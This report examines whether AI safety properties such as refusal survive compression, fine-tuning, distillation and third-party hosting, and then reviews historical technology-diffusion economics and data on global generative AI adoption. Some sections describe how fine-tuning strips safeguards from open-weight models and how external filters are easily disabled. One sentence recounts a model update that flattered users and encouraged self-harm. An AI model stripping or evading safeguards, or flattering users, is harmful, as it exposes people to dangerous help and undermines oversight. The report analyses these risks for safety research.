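# Whether safety properties survive when AI spreads through cheap, widely adopted models

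## Models, safety properties and what it means for one to survive

A safety property is a measurable feature of an AI model, or of the service around it, that lowers the chance of harm. The best-known example is refusal, where a model declines requests for dangerous help. Developers measure these properties when they release a model. But most people will use AI through free or cheap products, many of which run on a copy that someone other than the developer has compressed, retrained or hosted. A property measured at release may not hold in that copy. This depends first on whether the property is part of the model or of the service around it.

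### Weights, and how people reach them

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, or parameter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, training automatically adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, first on a very large amount of data (pre-training) and then on a smaller, selected set (post-training). The finished weights hold both the model's knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to refuse certain chemistry questions. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying its finished weights costs almost nothing.

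People rarely use a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. Safety features can be in the models or in the rest of the system.

A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API) without holding the weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, change and, with the right hardware, run. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as closed-weight models, and DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi as open-weight ones. Open-weight models are often loosely called "open source", although most of their developers keep the training data and code private. A model can be both hosted and open-weight.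 DeepSeek, for example, releases R1's weights and also runs an official service for the model.

A person can therefore reach a model through the developer's own service, through another company's host, or by running a copy. Many users of open models rent access from a host, because few individuals own the hardware that some of these models need. For example, the official guide for Kimi K2, cited in *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a study of how to check what such hosts serve, says the smallest installation for long inputs needs 16 specialised processors. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 providers listed on the platform AI Ping and found that 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model.

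Their main finding was that one model name covers many different services. They measured differences in price, speed and reliability, but *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports one directly relevant to safety. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters to OpenAI models by default, and OpenAI's own API does not apply them. So a host can add protection as well as drop it. It can also change the model without telling anyone. Of the seven hosts in *Silent Updates*, only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it serves each model.

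### How refusal gets in, and what people do to a model afterwards

Developers teach refusal in post-training. They first train the model on examples of good answers, including polite refusals. They then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. The model learns a tendency to refuse rather than following a written rule. Researchers usually measure this tendency by the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines.

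Quantization means storing a model's weights with fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Willison (2025), in *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, relays Google's figures for a model with 27 billion parameters, which shrinks from 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter to 14.1 gigabytes at 4 bits. Yvinec and Culliton (2025), in Google's announcement, also titled *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, note that the 4-bit version fits on a consumer graphics card. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes a format meant for phones that cuts the memory needs of one small model to one gigabyte.

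Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. It costs far less than training from scratch, and it lets people adapt a model to a language or profession that its developer neglected. In Uganda, for instance, the makers of the multilingual model Sunflower started from Qwen 3. Munga reports that for newer work they turned to Google's Gemma, whose smaller models need less computing power and can run on a phone.

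Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student is usually smaller and so cheaper to run, and it learns much of the teacher's skill without repeating the work that produced it. DeepSeek fine-tuned other models on R1's written-out reasoning, in one case reportedly for about $10,000.

A derivative is a model made from another by compression, further training or merging. People usually make one to save money or gain some ability, without considering refusal. But quantization and fine-tuning change the weights that produce refusal, and distillation trains a different set of weights. Each can therefore change a model's refusal rate, and only testing can show by how much.

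### Where a safety property sits

Some safety properties are part of a model's weights, such as refusal to answer harmful requests, or ignorance of hazardous material because the developer filtered it out of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* classes both as model-based defences, which are hard to separate from the model itself.

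Other properties belong to the service around the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of accounts for signs of misuse, and rules about who may open an account. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, gives a simple example. In the official service, software compares each user query with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, along with written safety standards. If that model finds a violation, the service retracts the exchange.

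DeepSeek tested R1 with and without its risk control system on 1,120 of its own questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and had a version of GPT-4o judge the answers. R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without the system and 8.5% with it. Part of the gain came from blunt rejections, which rose from 5.6% to 27.3% of answers. These results are for a model from early 2025, but they are a rare measurement of how much of a product's safety can lie outside the weights. Anyone who downloads R1 starts without the risk control system, so DeepSeek advised developers who build services on the model to set up a similar one.

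A third location is the continuing work of a provider, which can repair or withdraw a model after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to restore an earlier version because the model ran on its own servers. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that it can neither add mitigations nor revoke access after release. A developer can still halt further downloads, which slows the spread of a flawed model but leaves existing copies as they are.

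A downloaded copy carries only what the weights hold. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, states that safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. That is slightly too strong, because a copy also keeps any gaps in knowledge the developer created by filtering the training data. The same framework ranks such filtering among the most durable defences available.

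Developers can publish a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can choose not to use it. The safety classifier in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* is itself open-weight, and the announcement leaves developers who use it to decide "how, if at all" to act on its conclusions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that users of open-weight models can trivially disable external safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute still considers such safeguards worth having against accidents and unskilled misuse, and they give honest developers something to build on.

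A growing share of a model's safety may depend on safeguards that are not included when someone downloads it. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* quotes Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, as saying that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model". He was referring to AI agents, which act on a computer as well as answer questions. Their safety depends partly on the permissions they are given and the isolated environments they run in, neither of which is in the weights.

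### Survival and four ways to lose a property

Survival is the portion of a safety property, as measured at release, that is still present where people use the model. If L stands for the level of the property on a fixed test, scaled so that higher is safer, then

survival = L (in the copy people use) ÷ L (at release).

A value of 1 means the property is intact, and 0 means it is gone. For refusal, L is the refusal rate.

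The definition requires a choice of baseline, and that choice can change the result. An unaltered download of R1 has lost nothing compared with the bare model, but compared with DeepSeek's official service it has lost everything that the risk control system contributed. An experiment that compares a compressed copy with the original weights cannot detect the loss of that system.

Who does the testing also matters. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. If so, survival in an open-weight model is close to zero against a skilled and patient attacker, and the useful measurement is how much work the attacker must do. Whether safety properties survive in the copies that ordinary people pick up is an open empirical question. Tse and colleagues recommend using the worst case to decide whether to release a model, which is reasonable, but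 the worst case is a poor guide to what most users will encounter.

A copy may lack a safety property for four reasons. The simplest is that the property was never there. The developer may have done little safety training, or the training may work in English but fail in a language that the data barely covered. A survival ratio is of little use for such a model because its denominator is close to zero, but the model's users are still unprotected.

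Safety properties can also be damaged by accident. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets weakened a model's safeguards. Someone who adapts a model to medical notes or legal drafting has no obvious reason to suspect this and may never test for it.

People also remove safety properties deliberately. Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A single capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which anyone can then download and use without the team's skill.

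Finally, a safety property can be lost because it was implemented outside the weights. Even a perfect copy of gpt-oss lacks the protections of OpenAI's products, and the company's model card warns that some developers will need extra safeguards to replicate them.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of loss may do nothing for another. Training a model to resist tampering cannot restore a filter that was never in the model file. A host that installs good filters protects its own customers, but not people who run the model at home. A single copy can also lose several safety properties at once. For example, a small company might fine-tune a model, accidentally weaken its refusals, and then offer it to the public without any filter.

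### The use-weighted rate

Survival describes one copy or one service. To describe what a whole population encounters, one has to average over the channels through which people reach models and count each by how much they use it. The use-weighted rate does this:

S = u₁L₁ + u₂L₂ + … + uₙLₙ

S is the sum, over all channels, of each channel's share of use (u) times the level of the safety property in that channel (L). The shares add up to 1. The three channels are the coarsest possible division, and hosts that differ, as Azure and OpenAI's own API do, can each count as a separate channel.

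The shares must reflect actual use, which the available proxies measure imperfectly. Li and colleagues found that the number of providers offering a model does not reliably indicate its traffic. A fair number listed Alibaba's QwQ-32B, but it received few requests. Download counts are similarly unreliable, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

No single study measures both shares and levels across all the channels. Adoption data help estimate u and model tests help estimate L, so any value of S that combines them is an inference. It rests on the assumption that a channel's level, measured on a researcher's test questions, also holds for the people who use that channel in their own languages and for their own purposes.

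The shares in S can count either all use or only attempted misuse. Counting all use measures the protection behind an average request, while counting attempted misuse measures the protection against someone who wants to do harm. The second figure may be much lower, because such a person can look for the channel with the weakest protection. A channel with a small share of all use may then have a large share of misuse. The second figure is also harder to estimate. Developers cannot observe what people do with downloaded weights, so the share of misuse that runs through private copies has to be assumed, preferably as a range.

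## Adoption lags and intensity of use over two centuries

Calculating a use-weighted rate requires knowing how much people use each channel. AI is too new to have a long record of this, but economists have measured when older technologies, from cotton spindles to the internet, reached different countries and how much people there used them. These data don't cover safety, so they are relevant only to the shares of use.

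Economists separate two margins of diffusion. The extensive margin is whether and when a technology arrives in a country, measured by the adoption lag, the time between invention and arrival. The intensive margin is how much a country uses the technology after it arrives, relative to the size of its economy. For example, a country with a single telephone line has adopted the telephone on the extensive margin, even though almost nobody there can make a call.

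### Why S-shaped curves fit poorly

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches traced the spread of hybrid corn across American states. The share of land planted with it grew slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. Researchers describe this S-shape with the logistic function:

share at time t = δ₁ ÷ (1 + e^−(δ₂ + δ₃t))

Here δ₁ is the final share, δ₃ is the speed of adoption, and δ₂ places the curve in time. *Technology Diffusion*, a survey by Comin and Mestieri (2013), reports that such curves fit well when researchers count adopters as a share of a fixed number of potential adopters. A common explanation for the slow start is that people learn about a technology from those who already have it.

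A count of adopters doesn't measure how much each one uses a technology. A company counts as one adopter whether one of its workers uses a machine or all of them do. Intensity of use can matter a great deal. Around 1910, differences in how intensively cotton mills used their spindles and looms accounted for most of the productivity gap between countries.

To measure intensity of use, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn built the CHAT (Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology) dataset. It covers 104 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years, with measures such as card payments per person rather than the share of people who own a card. When they and their colleagues fitted logistic curves to an early version of the data, the curves fit poorly in 53% of 3,921 cases. In more than half of those cases, use of the technology had no fixed ceiling. A country can keep adding cars or air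 freight long after everyone who wants them has some access. Use per person can also fall, as it did for cars in Tanzania, where the population grew faster than the number of vehicles.

On a logarithmic scale, most curves rise steeply at first and then flatten, and a given technology's curve has a similar shape in every country. From country to country, the curves differ mainly in how far right they sit and how high they reach.

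### Estimating when a technology arrived

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, a 2008 draft of a paper published in 2010, Comin and Hobijn used this regularity to estimate adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. They inferred each technology's arrival date from the bend in the curve, so they did not need a record of the first telephone or tractor in each country.

The model treats a technology as a group of production methods, each built into its own type of machine, such as successive versions of the tractor. A supplier introduces a new version only when the expected profits cover the fixed cost of introducing it, so higher barriers mean a longer adoption lag. Once a version is available, its productivity determines how many units firms want.

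New versions of a technology raise productivity because they are better than the old ones and because they give firms a wider range to choose from. The gain from a wider range is large when a country has only a few versions and shrinks as more arrive, so use of the technology grows fastest just after it arrives and then slows. If two countries are otherwise alike but the curve of use over time is still bending sharply in only one of them, the technology must have reached that country more recently.

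Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs, and about two thirds produced plausible and precise estimates. The average adoption lag was 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries explained 18%.

According to the 2013 survey, a technology invented ten years later than another had an adoption lag about four years shorter. Lags shortened throughout the two centuries, so computers and recent globalisation cannot have started the trend. Comin and Hobijn estimated that the timing of adoption accounts for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

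### Separating arrival from use

Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to measure both margins. Their final manuscript (2017) covers 25 technologies in 139 countries. In lightly simplified notation, the main equation is:

q(c,τ,t) = β₀(c,t) + β₁(c,τ) + y(c,t) + β₂(τ)·t + β₃(τ)·[(μ − 1)·ln(t − τ − D(c,τ)) − (1 − α)·(y(c,t) − l(c,t))] + ε(c,τ,t)

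The letters in brackets show what each term depends on: the country c, the technology τ and the year t. The symbol τ also stands for the year of invention. The terms are:

- q is the log of the amount of the technology in use. Depending on the technology, this is either output, such as tonnes of steel, or equipment, such as the number of computers.
- β₀ captures conditions that affect all technologies in a country at a given time, such as the general efficiency of its economy.
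- β₁ is a constant for each pair of country and technology. It sets the height of the curve and contains the intensity of use.
- y is the log of the country's total income. Its coefficient is one, so a country with twice the income uses twice as much of the technology, other things being equal.
- β₂·t is a steady trend that reflects improvements in the technology and is the same in every country.
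- ln(t − τ − D) is the log of the number of years since the technology arrived, where D is the adoption lag. If a technology from 1973 has a lag of 14 years, it arrived in 1987, and by 1990 this number is three.
- (1 − α)·(y − l) adjusts for wages, which make production more expensive in richer countries. Here l is the log of population, so y − l is the log of income per person. Comin and Mestieri set 1 − α to 0.7, the share of American income that goes to labour.
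- μ reflects how easily one version of a technology can replace another. They set it to 1.3, based on earlier estimates of price markups.
- β₃ determines how strongly productivity and costs affect use. It also governs how sharply the curve bends, and it is the same in every country.
- ε is the error, the part of the data that the equation does not explain.

Comin and Mestieri first estimated β₂ and β₃ from the United States, the United Kingdom and France, which have the longest and most reliable records. They then held these values fixed and estimated D and β₁ for every pair. Finally, they calculated intensity relative to the average of 17 Western countries, a group that includes Japan:

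ln(intensity) = (β₁ − β₁ in the West) ÷ β₃ + (γ ÷ 2) × (D − D in the West)

Here γ is the yearly productivity gain from new versions of the technology. The second part of the formula corrects for a late start, so that a country does not appear to use the technology less just because it received it later.

The diffusion curves for personal computers in the United States and Vietnam show both the adoption lag and the difference in intensity of use. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) point out in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* that Vietnam reached the American level of 1980 in 1994, a horizontal gap of 14 years. Vietnam's curve also flattens at a lower level, and the vertical gap that remains is the difference in intensity. If Vietnam had only started later, its curve would follow the American one at a constant delay and eventually reach the same height.

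Indonesia's lag behind the United Kingdom in adopting steamships and motor ships (the horizontal gap) is much longer than the lag for computers, but the long-run difference in how intensively the two countries used ships (the vertical gap) is smaller.

The 14-year figure reflects intensity of use as well as adoption lag, because a country with a lower curve takes longer to reach any given level of use even if the technology arrived there on the same day. The same is true of the "usage lags" in the 2013 survey. For example, Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949. That 41-year gap combines late arrival with low intensity, and separating them requires the full equation.

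### Faster arrival and a wider gap in use

Comin and Mestieri estimate an average adoption lag of 42 years across all 25 technologies. The table shows their averages for ten of them, with intensity converted from logs into a percentage of the Western level.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity (% of Western level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
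| Steamships and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 71 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 | 30 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Adoption lags fell everywhere, but faster outside the West. With each later year of invention, the lag fell by 0.76% in Western countries and 1.06% elsewhere. The fitted trends imply that the gap between the two groups narrowed from about 42 years for a technology invented in 1820 to three to four years for one invented in 1983.

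The gap in intensity of use, by contrast, widened. Outside the West, intensity relative to the Western level fell by 0.5% for each year later a technology was invented. The fitted trend implies 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 and about 24% for one invented in 1983. The average across all technologies is 47%, but this includes Western countries, so the figure for the rest of the world is lower.

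This second trend is much looser than the first. In Fink and colleagues' regression for developing economies before 1990, the year of invention explains 43% of the variation in (log) lags, but in Comin and Mestieri's it explains only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West. The averages in the table also look more like a drop in the late nineteenth century than a steady decline, since the internet's is higher than the car's. Comin and Mestieri considered a single break around 1860 but found that a straight line fits somewhat better. There is strong evidence that poorer countries use most technologies less, but weaker evidence that each new generation of technology widens the gap.

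### How much of the income gap this explains

In 1820 average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. To see how much of this divergence could be explained by technology, Comin and Mestieri put the estimated trends in adoption lags and intensity of use into a model of economic growth. The simulated income gap widened by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000. The actual factor was 3.9, so they attribute about 75% of the divergence to differences in how technology spread.

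In the nineteenth century, adoption lags and intensity of use each accounted for about half of the simulated divergence. Western countries began to benefit from industrial technologies around 1830, while growth elsewhere took off only around 1870. In the twentieth century, shorter lags helped poorer countries catch up, but the growing gap in intensity more than offset this.

The separate effects of adoption lags and intensity of use therefore do not add up to the 75%. When Comin and Mestieri kept intensity at its pre-industrial level, relative incomes in 2000 were almost the same as in 1820. When they instead kept lags at their pre-industrial level, the income gap widened by a factor of 3.5, more than in the full simulation.

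The total share also depends on the method. It was 80% in a 2013 draft of the paper, and in the final version it falls to 67% if demand for technology can rise faster than income. All these figures come from simulations, which show that differences in diffusion are large enough to produce most of the income gap but cannot rule out that low income was itself a cause of low use.

### Weak points in the data and the method

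Records of old technologies are incomplete. Stokey (2018), in *Technology Diffusion*, notes that much data was missing even from an early study by Comin and Hobijn that covered only 23 developed countries. In the larger sample, only nine countries have data for all 25 technologies. Comin and Mestieri had 1,841 country-technology pairs and kept the 65% with plausible and precise estimates. Most of the pairs with implausible estimates lacked data from the early years of diffusion, when the adoption curve bends. The estimates for spindles use data from 23 countries, and those for heart surgery use data from 16.

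A deeper problem is that arrival dates are inferred from the shape of a curve, and so depend on the assumption that a technology has the same curvature in every country. Suppose a government subsidised tractors for ten years and then stopped. Tractor use would rise quickly and flatten, which could make the estimated arrival date too recent. Comin and Mestieri acknowledge that they cannot rule out such a bias. When they let curvature differ between countries, they found no significant difference in 94% of cases, and the new lags correlated closely with the original ones. This is reassuring, although a real difference may not show up in a short or noisy series.

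The term β₀ should capture conditions in each country, but the data were too incomplete to estimate it country by country, so Comin and Mestieri estimated it for only two groups, Western countries and everyone else. Splitting the second group into four by income hardly changed the results.

Intensity has a different weakness. It combines the effects of taxes, missing roads, lack of credit and anything else that keeps use of a technology low in one country, and the equation cannot separate them. Comin and Mestieri looked for an explanation of the divergence and did not find one. For example, the amount of capital a technology requires has no clear relation to when it was invented. So their results cannot show which policy would raise use of a new technology, or whether AI will follow the same pattern.

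### Does the pattern hold for digital technologies?

Fink and colleagues at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) re-estimated the model in 2026 with 31 technologies, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile networks. The average lag across all 31 is 41 years, close to the earlier result. Among the six additions, the average lag ranges from two years for 4G to 56 for solar power, and technologies that need new physical infrastructure still spread slowly.

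Their most hopeful finding is that the gap in intensity has begun to close for technologies invented after 1990. They put the intensity of developing economies at 98% of the level in advanced economies for 3G and 135% for 4G. But these figures are based on how many people live within reach of a mobile network, not on who owns a phone, who can afford data, or how much anyone uses it. Although the result is good evidence that networks have reached poorer countries, it is weak evidence that people there use them as much as people in advanced economies do.

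It also rests on only three technologies, 2G, 3G and 4G, all from the same industry. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter based on these estimates, cautions that some of the narrowing may reflect the low cost and adaptability of newer technologies.

WIPO left generative AI out of the estimates because long-run data do not exist yet. But according to its *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. If AI reaches countries within days, almost all the difference between them must be in how many people use it, how much they use it and which version they get.

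### What the diffusion data leave out

None of these datasets records the quality of the technologies that arrived. CHAT counts cars without recording whether they have seat belts, and tonnes of steel without recording how good the steel is.

In the model behind the equation, Comin and Mestieri also assume that a given version of a technology is equally productive in every country. If a manufacturer sold a stripped-down version in poorer markets, the difference would either be missing from the data or show up as lower intensity. Assuming that quality stays the same as a technology spreads is reasonable for a study of economic growth over two centuries, but it means that their results cannot be evidence that safety survives.

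The model defines the adoption lag as the age of the newest version in use, so a country with a lag of 14 years is always 14 years behind the latest improvements. If safety features arrived only with new versions, they would be equally late. But they may not follow this pattern, because a seller can leave a safety feature out of a new product or stop supporting an old product, as happens with security updates on cheap phones.

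### A precedent from cheap cars

Cars are one of the few technologies for which independent testers have measured the safety of the versions sold in poorer countries. In January 2014 Global NCAP, which promotes independent crash tests, published its first results for cars sold in India. It tested the entry-level versions of five popular small cars, including the Tata Nano and the Maruti Suzuki Alto 800, in a frontal crash at 64 kilometres per hour. None had airbags, and all scored zero out of five stars for adult protection.

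The causes differed from car to car. The Volkswagen Polo had a stable body, and its main problem was a lack of airbags. Volkswagen made two front airbags standard in India, and the improved car earned four stars. The Nano, the Alto and the Hyundai i10 had bodies that gave way in the crash, and Global NCAP concluded that airbags alone would not make them safe.

India then required new models to pass a frontal crash test from October 2017 and extended the rule to existing models two years later. It made a driver's airbag compulsory in 2019 and later added one for the front passenger. In December 2018 the Tata Nexon became the first car made and sold in India to earn five stars from Global NCAP. The government launched its own rating programme in 2023.

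But the legal minimum remained well below what the testers considered safe. India's compulsory frontal test used a lower speed of 56 kilometres per hour. In 2020, Global NCAP gave zero stars to the Maruti Suzuki S-Presso, which was legal to sell.

Latin NCAP, a sister programme, found similar problems in Latin America. In 2013 it gave zero stars to the Nissan Tsuru, one of the cheapest cars in Mexico, whose design dated from the early 1990s. In 2016, testers crashed a Tsuru into a Nissan Versa, the company's cheapest saloon in the United States. The results indicated that the Tsuru's driver would probably have died. Shortly before the test, Nissan announced that it would end production of the Tsuru in 2017. Brazil had required front airbags and anti-lock brakes on all new cars since 2014.

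These cases show that a product can reach poorer buyers without protection that is standard elsewhere, and that manufacturers can often add it once someone measures the difference. They do not show how much of the improvement came from publicity rather than regulation, since the two overlapped. Star ratings also measure performance in a set crash test, not deaths on the road. The programmes tightened their criteria over time, so a star from 2014 is not equivalent to one from 2024.

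For AI, the most useful part of the precedent is that Global NCAP tested the basic version that people on low incomes were likely to buy, rather than the best-equipped one. The equivalent for a language model would be to test the compressed copy or the free service that people use, rather than the original weights on the developer's servers. The comparison fails for withdrawal, because the supply of new Tsurus ended when Nissan stopped making them, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep distributing it after the developer withdraws it.

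## How generative AI is spreading across countries

Because ChatGPT reached virtually every country within days, the adoption lag for generative AI is close to zero, and nearly all the difference between countries lies in the intensive margin. For AI it helps to split that margin into two parts:

use per person = user share × average use per user

User share is the percentage of a population that used an AI product at least once in a given period. Estimates of user share exist for most countries, but average use per user is much harder to find because each company has usage data only for its own products.

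### User share in the Global North and South

Microsoft publishes the widest set of estimates, covering people aged 15 to 64 in 147 countries and regions. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) covers both halves of 2025, and its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) adds the first quarter of 2026. The latest edition, published on 21 September 2026, covers the second quarter, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarizes its figures in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Global North is, broadly, the richer countries, and the Global South is the rest.

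| Period | World (%) | Global North (%) | Global South (%) | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio of North to South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft calls this a widening divide, and the gap between North and South did grow from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points. But the ratio hardly changed, because user share rose by 26% in the North and 24% in the South. When two unequal shares grow at the same percentage rate, the gap in points widens. For example, if one group goes from 10% to 20% and the other from 20% to 40%, the gap doubles but the ratio stays at two.

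The same choice of measure explains Microsoft's statement that adoption grew more than twice as fast in the North as in the South in early 2026. Microsoft compared gains in percentage points, which were 2.8 in the North and 1.3 in the South. Relative to its previous level, adoption grew 11% in the North and 9% in the South. In the second quarter, relative growth was slightly faster in the South, at 5.2% against 4.7% in the North.

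The gap in percentage points is the better measure of how many people are gaining access. Out of every 100 people of working age, the North added about six users over the whole period and the South three. To judge whether the South is falling further behind in relative terms, the ratio is more useful, and it shows no clear change. The South would reach the North's present level in about three years if its share kept growing by the same percentage each year, or in more than four if it kept growing by the same number of points. Both projections are weak because they rest on four observations over little more than a year.

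People in the South are less likely to use AI than people in the North, but the table's figures imply that about two thirds of the world's AI users already live in the South. For the world average to be 18.8%, about 79% of working-age people must live there. Multiplying each region's share of that population by its usage rate gives the two-thirds figure.

### How Microsoft estimates the figures

These percentages come from a model rather than a survey. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe the method. Windows computers send Microsoft usage data, known as telemetry, unless their owners opt out. The data show whether someone visited any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The basic formula is:

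user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of the population with a computer or tablet × mobile scaling factor

For the first term, Misra and colleagues count only people with at least 90 minutes of activity of any kind on their device in a month. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out that a single visit to an AI service therefore counts as much as daily use.

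In countries where unusually many people opt out, the model blends the country's figure with the global average. Suppose 30% of the observed users in a country use AI, the global average is 20%, and the country's opt-in rate is half the average rate. The model gives the two figures equal weight, so the estimate is 25%. This makes estimates more stable for countries with little data, including parts of Europe, but it may also make those countries look closer to the global average than they are.

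The second term rescales the number of computers and tablets per person so that the country with the fewest gets 0.1. Without this floor, the estimates for the poorest countries would be implausibly low. The third term uses web traffic to extend the result to phones. Here Misra and colleagues assume that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide their other internet use. Finally, the model subtracts people counted twice. If 10% of a population uses AI on a computer and 12% on a phone, they assume that 1.2% uses it on both, so the estimate for total use is 20.8%. They acknowledge that the true overlap is probably larger, which would make the estimates slightly too high.

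The phone adjustment matters most in countries where few people own computers, which are also where Microsoft observes the fewest people directly. Windows users in poor countries are probably richer and better educated than most of the population, so the method may overstate use there. But it can also miss people who use an assistant inside a messaging app and never visit one of the 19 services, so the net effect is unknown.

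Misra and colleagues assigned some countries a regional average instead of their own estimate, so Nigeria, Ghana and Niger all appear at 8.71%. This is a large gap in the data, because Nigeria has more than 200 million people.

China is a larger source of possible error. The 19 services include DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but not ByteDance's Doubao or Moonshot's Kimi. Telemetry from China is also incomplete, as it is from Russia and Iran. The South must include China to hold 79% of the world's working-age population, so an undercount in China lowers the South's overall figure. China has roughly a quarter of the South's working-age people. If its true user share were ten points higher than Microsoft's estimate, the ratio of North to South would fall from 1.78 to about 1.55. That possible error is much larger than any change in the ratio since early 2025, so the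 series cannot show whether the relative gap is growing or shrinking.

The method also leaves out most of the ways people use open-weight models. It counts visits to DeepSeek's website, but not use of a local company's app built on DeepSeek's weights or of a copy that someone runs at home. The series is therefore evidence of how many people use well-known hosted products, but it does not provide the shares of use through other hosts and private copies, which are needed to calculate a use-weighted rate.

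### Where services are blocked

Countries where American services are restricted or access to foreign technology is limited are a good test of the claim that AI has arrived everywhere. Microsoft names China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus among them, and all five have AI users. In China, about 8% of people already used generative AI before DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025. That free, easily accessible product then more than doubled the share, to 20%.

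Restrictions seem to reduce use. In Cuba, about 8% of people with internet access used AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 24% in the Dominican Republic and 26% in Jamaica. The figure was also 8% in Russia, compared with 20% in Mexico, which has a similar income per person. But Armenia and Kyrgyzstan had shares as low as Russia's, and Microsoft does not list either as a restricted market. Part of the difference must have another cause, perhaps language or a preference for services Microsoft does not track.

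Use in some of these countries is now growing faster than the world average. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, user share rose by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia, compared with 18% globally. Telemetry from Iran and Russia is too sparse to give much confidence in their exact figures. Still, nothing in the data resembles the decades-long delays seen with earlier technologies. A block mainly affects which product people use and how many people use it.

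### Where people lack a connection

Poor connectivity is a more serious exception to the idea of near-instant arrival. Misra and colleagues cite an estimate that only 27% of people in low-income countries are online. A chatbot may be available in a country from its first day, but that means little to someone without electricity or a phone. Microsoft compares access to AI with access to the things it depends on:

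| Share of the population with | Global North (%) | Global South (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1 | 88.9 | 1.10 |
| Internet access | 90.1 | 65.7 | 1.37 |
| Digital skills | 70.1 | 48.2 | 1.45 |
| Generative AI use (first quarter of 2026) | 27.5 | 15.4 | 1.79 |

Dividing AI use by internet access gives the share of internet users who use AI, which is about 31% in the North and 23% in the South. The ratio between these shares is 1.30, compared with 1.79 without this adjustment. Unequal internet access therefore accounts for a large part of the gap, but a difference remains among people who are online.

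Misra and colleagues found that, in the 15 countries with the lowest internet access among those with enough data, an average of 23% of people online used AI, compared with 20% in the other countries. In Zambia, 12% of the whole population used AI, compared with 34% of those online. In Pakistan, the shares were 10% and 33%. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle in these countries is access rather than lack of demand. The 23% average gives each country equal weight, whereas the figure for the South as a whole depends heavily on populous countries such as China and Indonesia, where about 16% to 17% of people online used AI.

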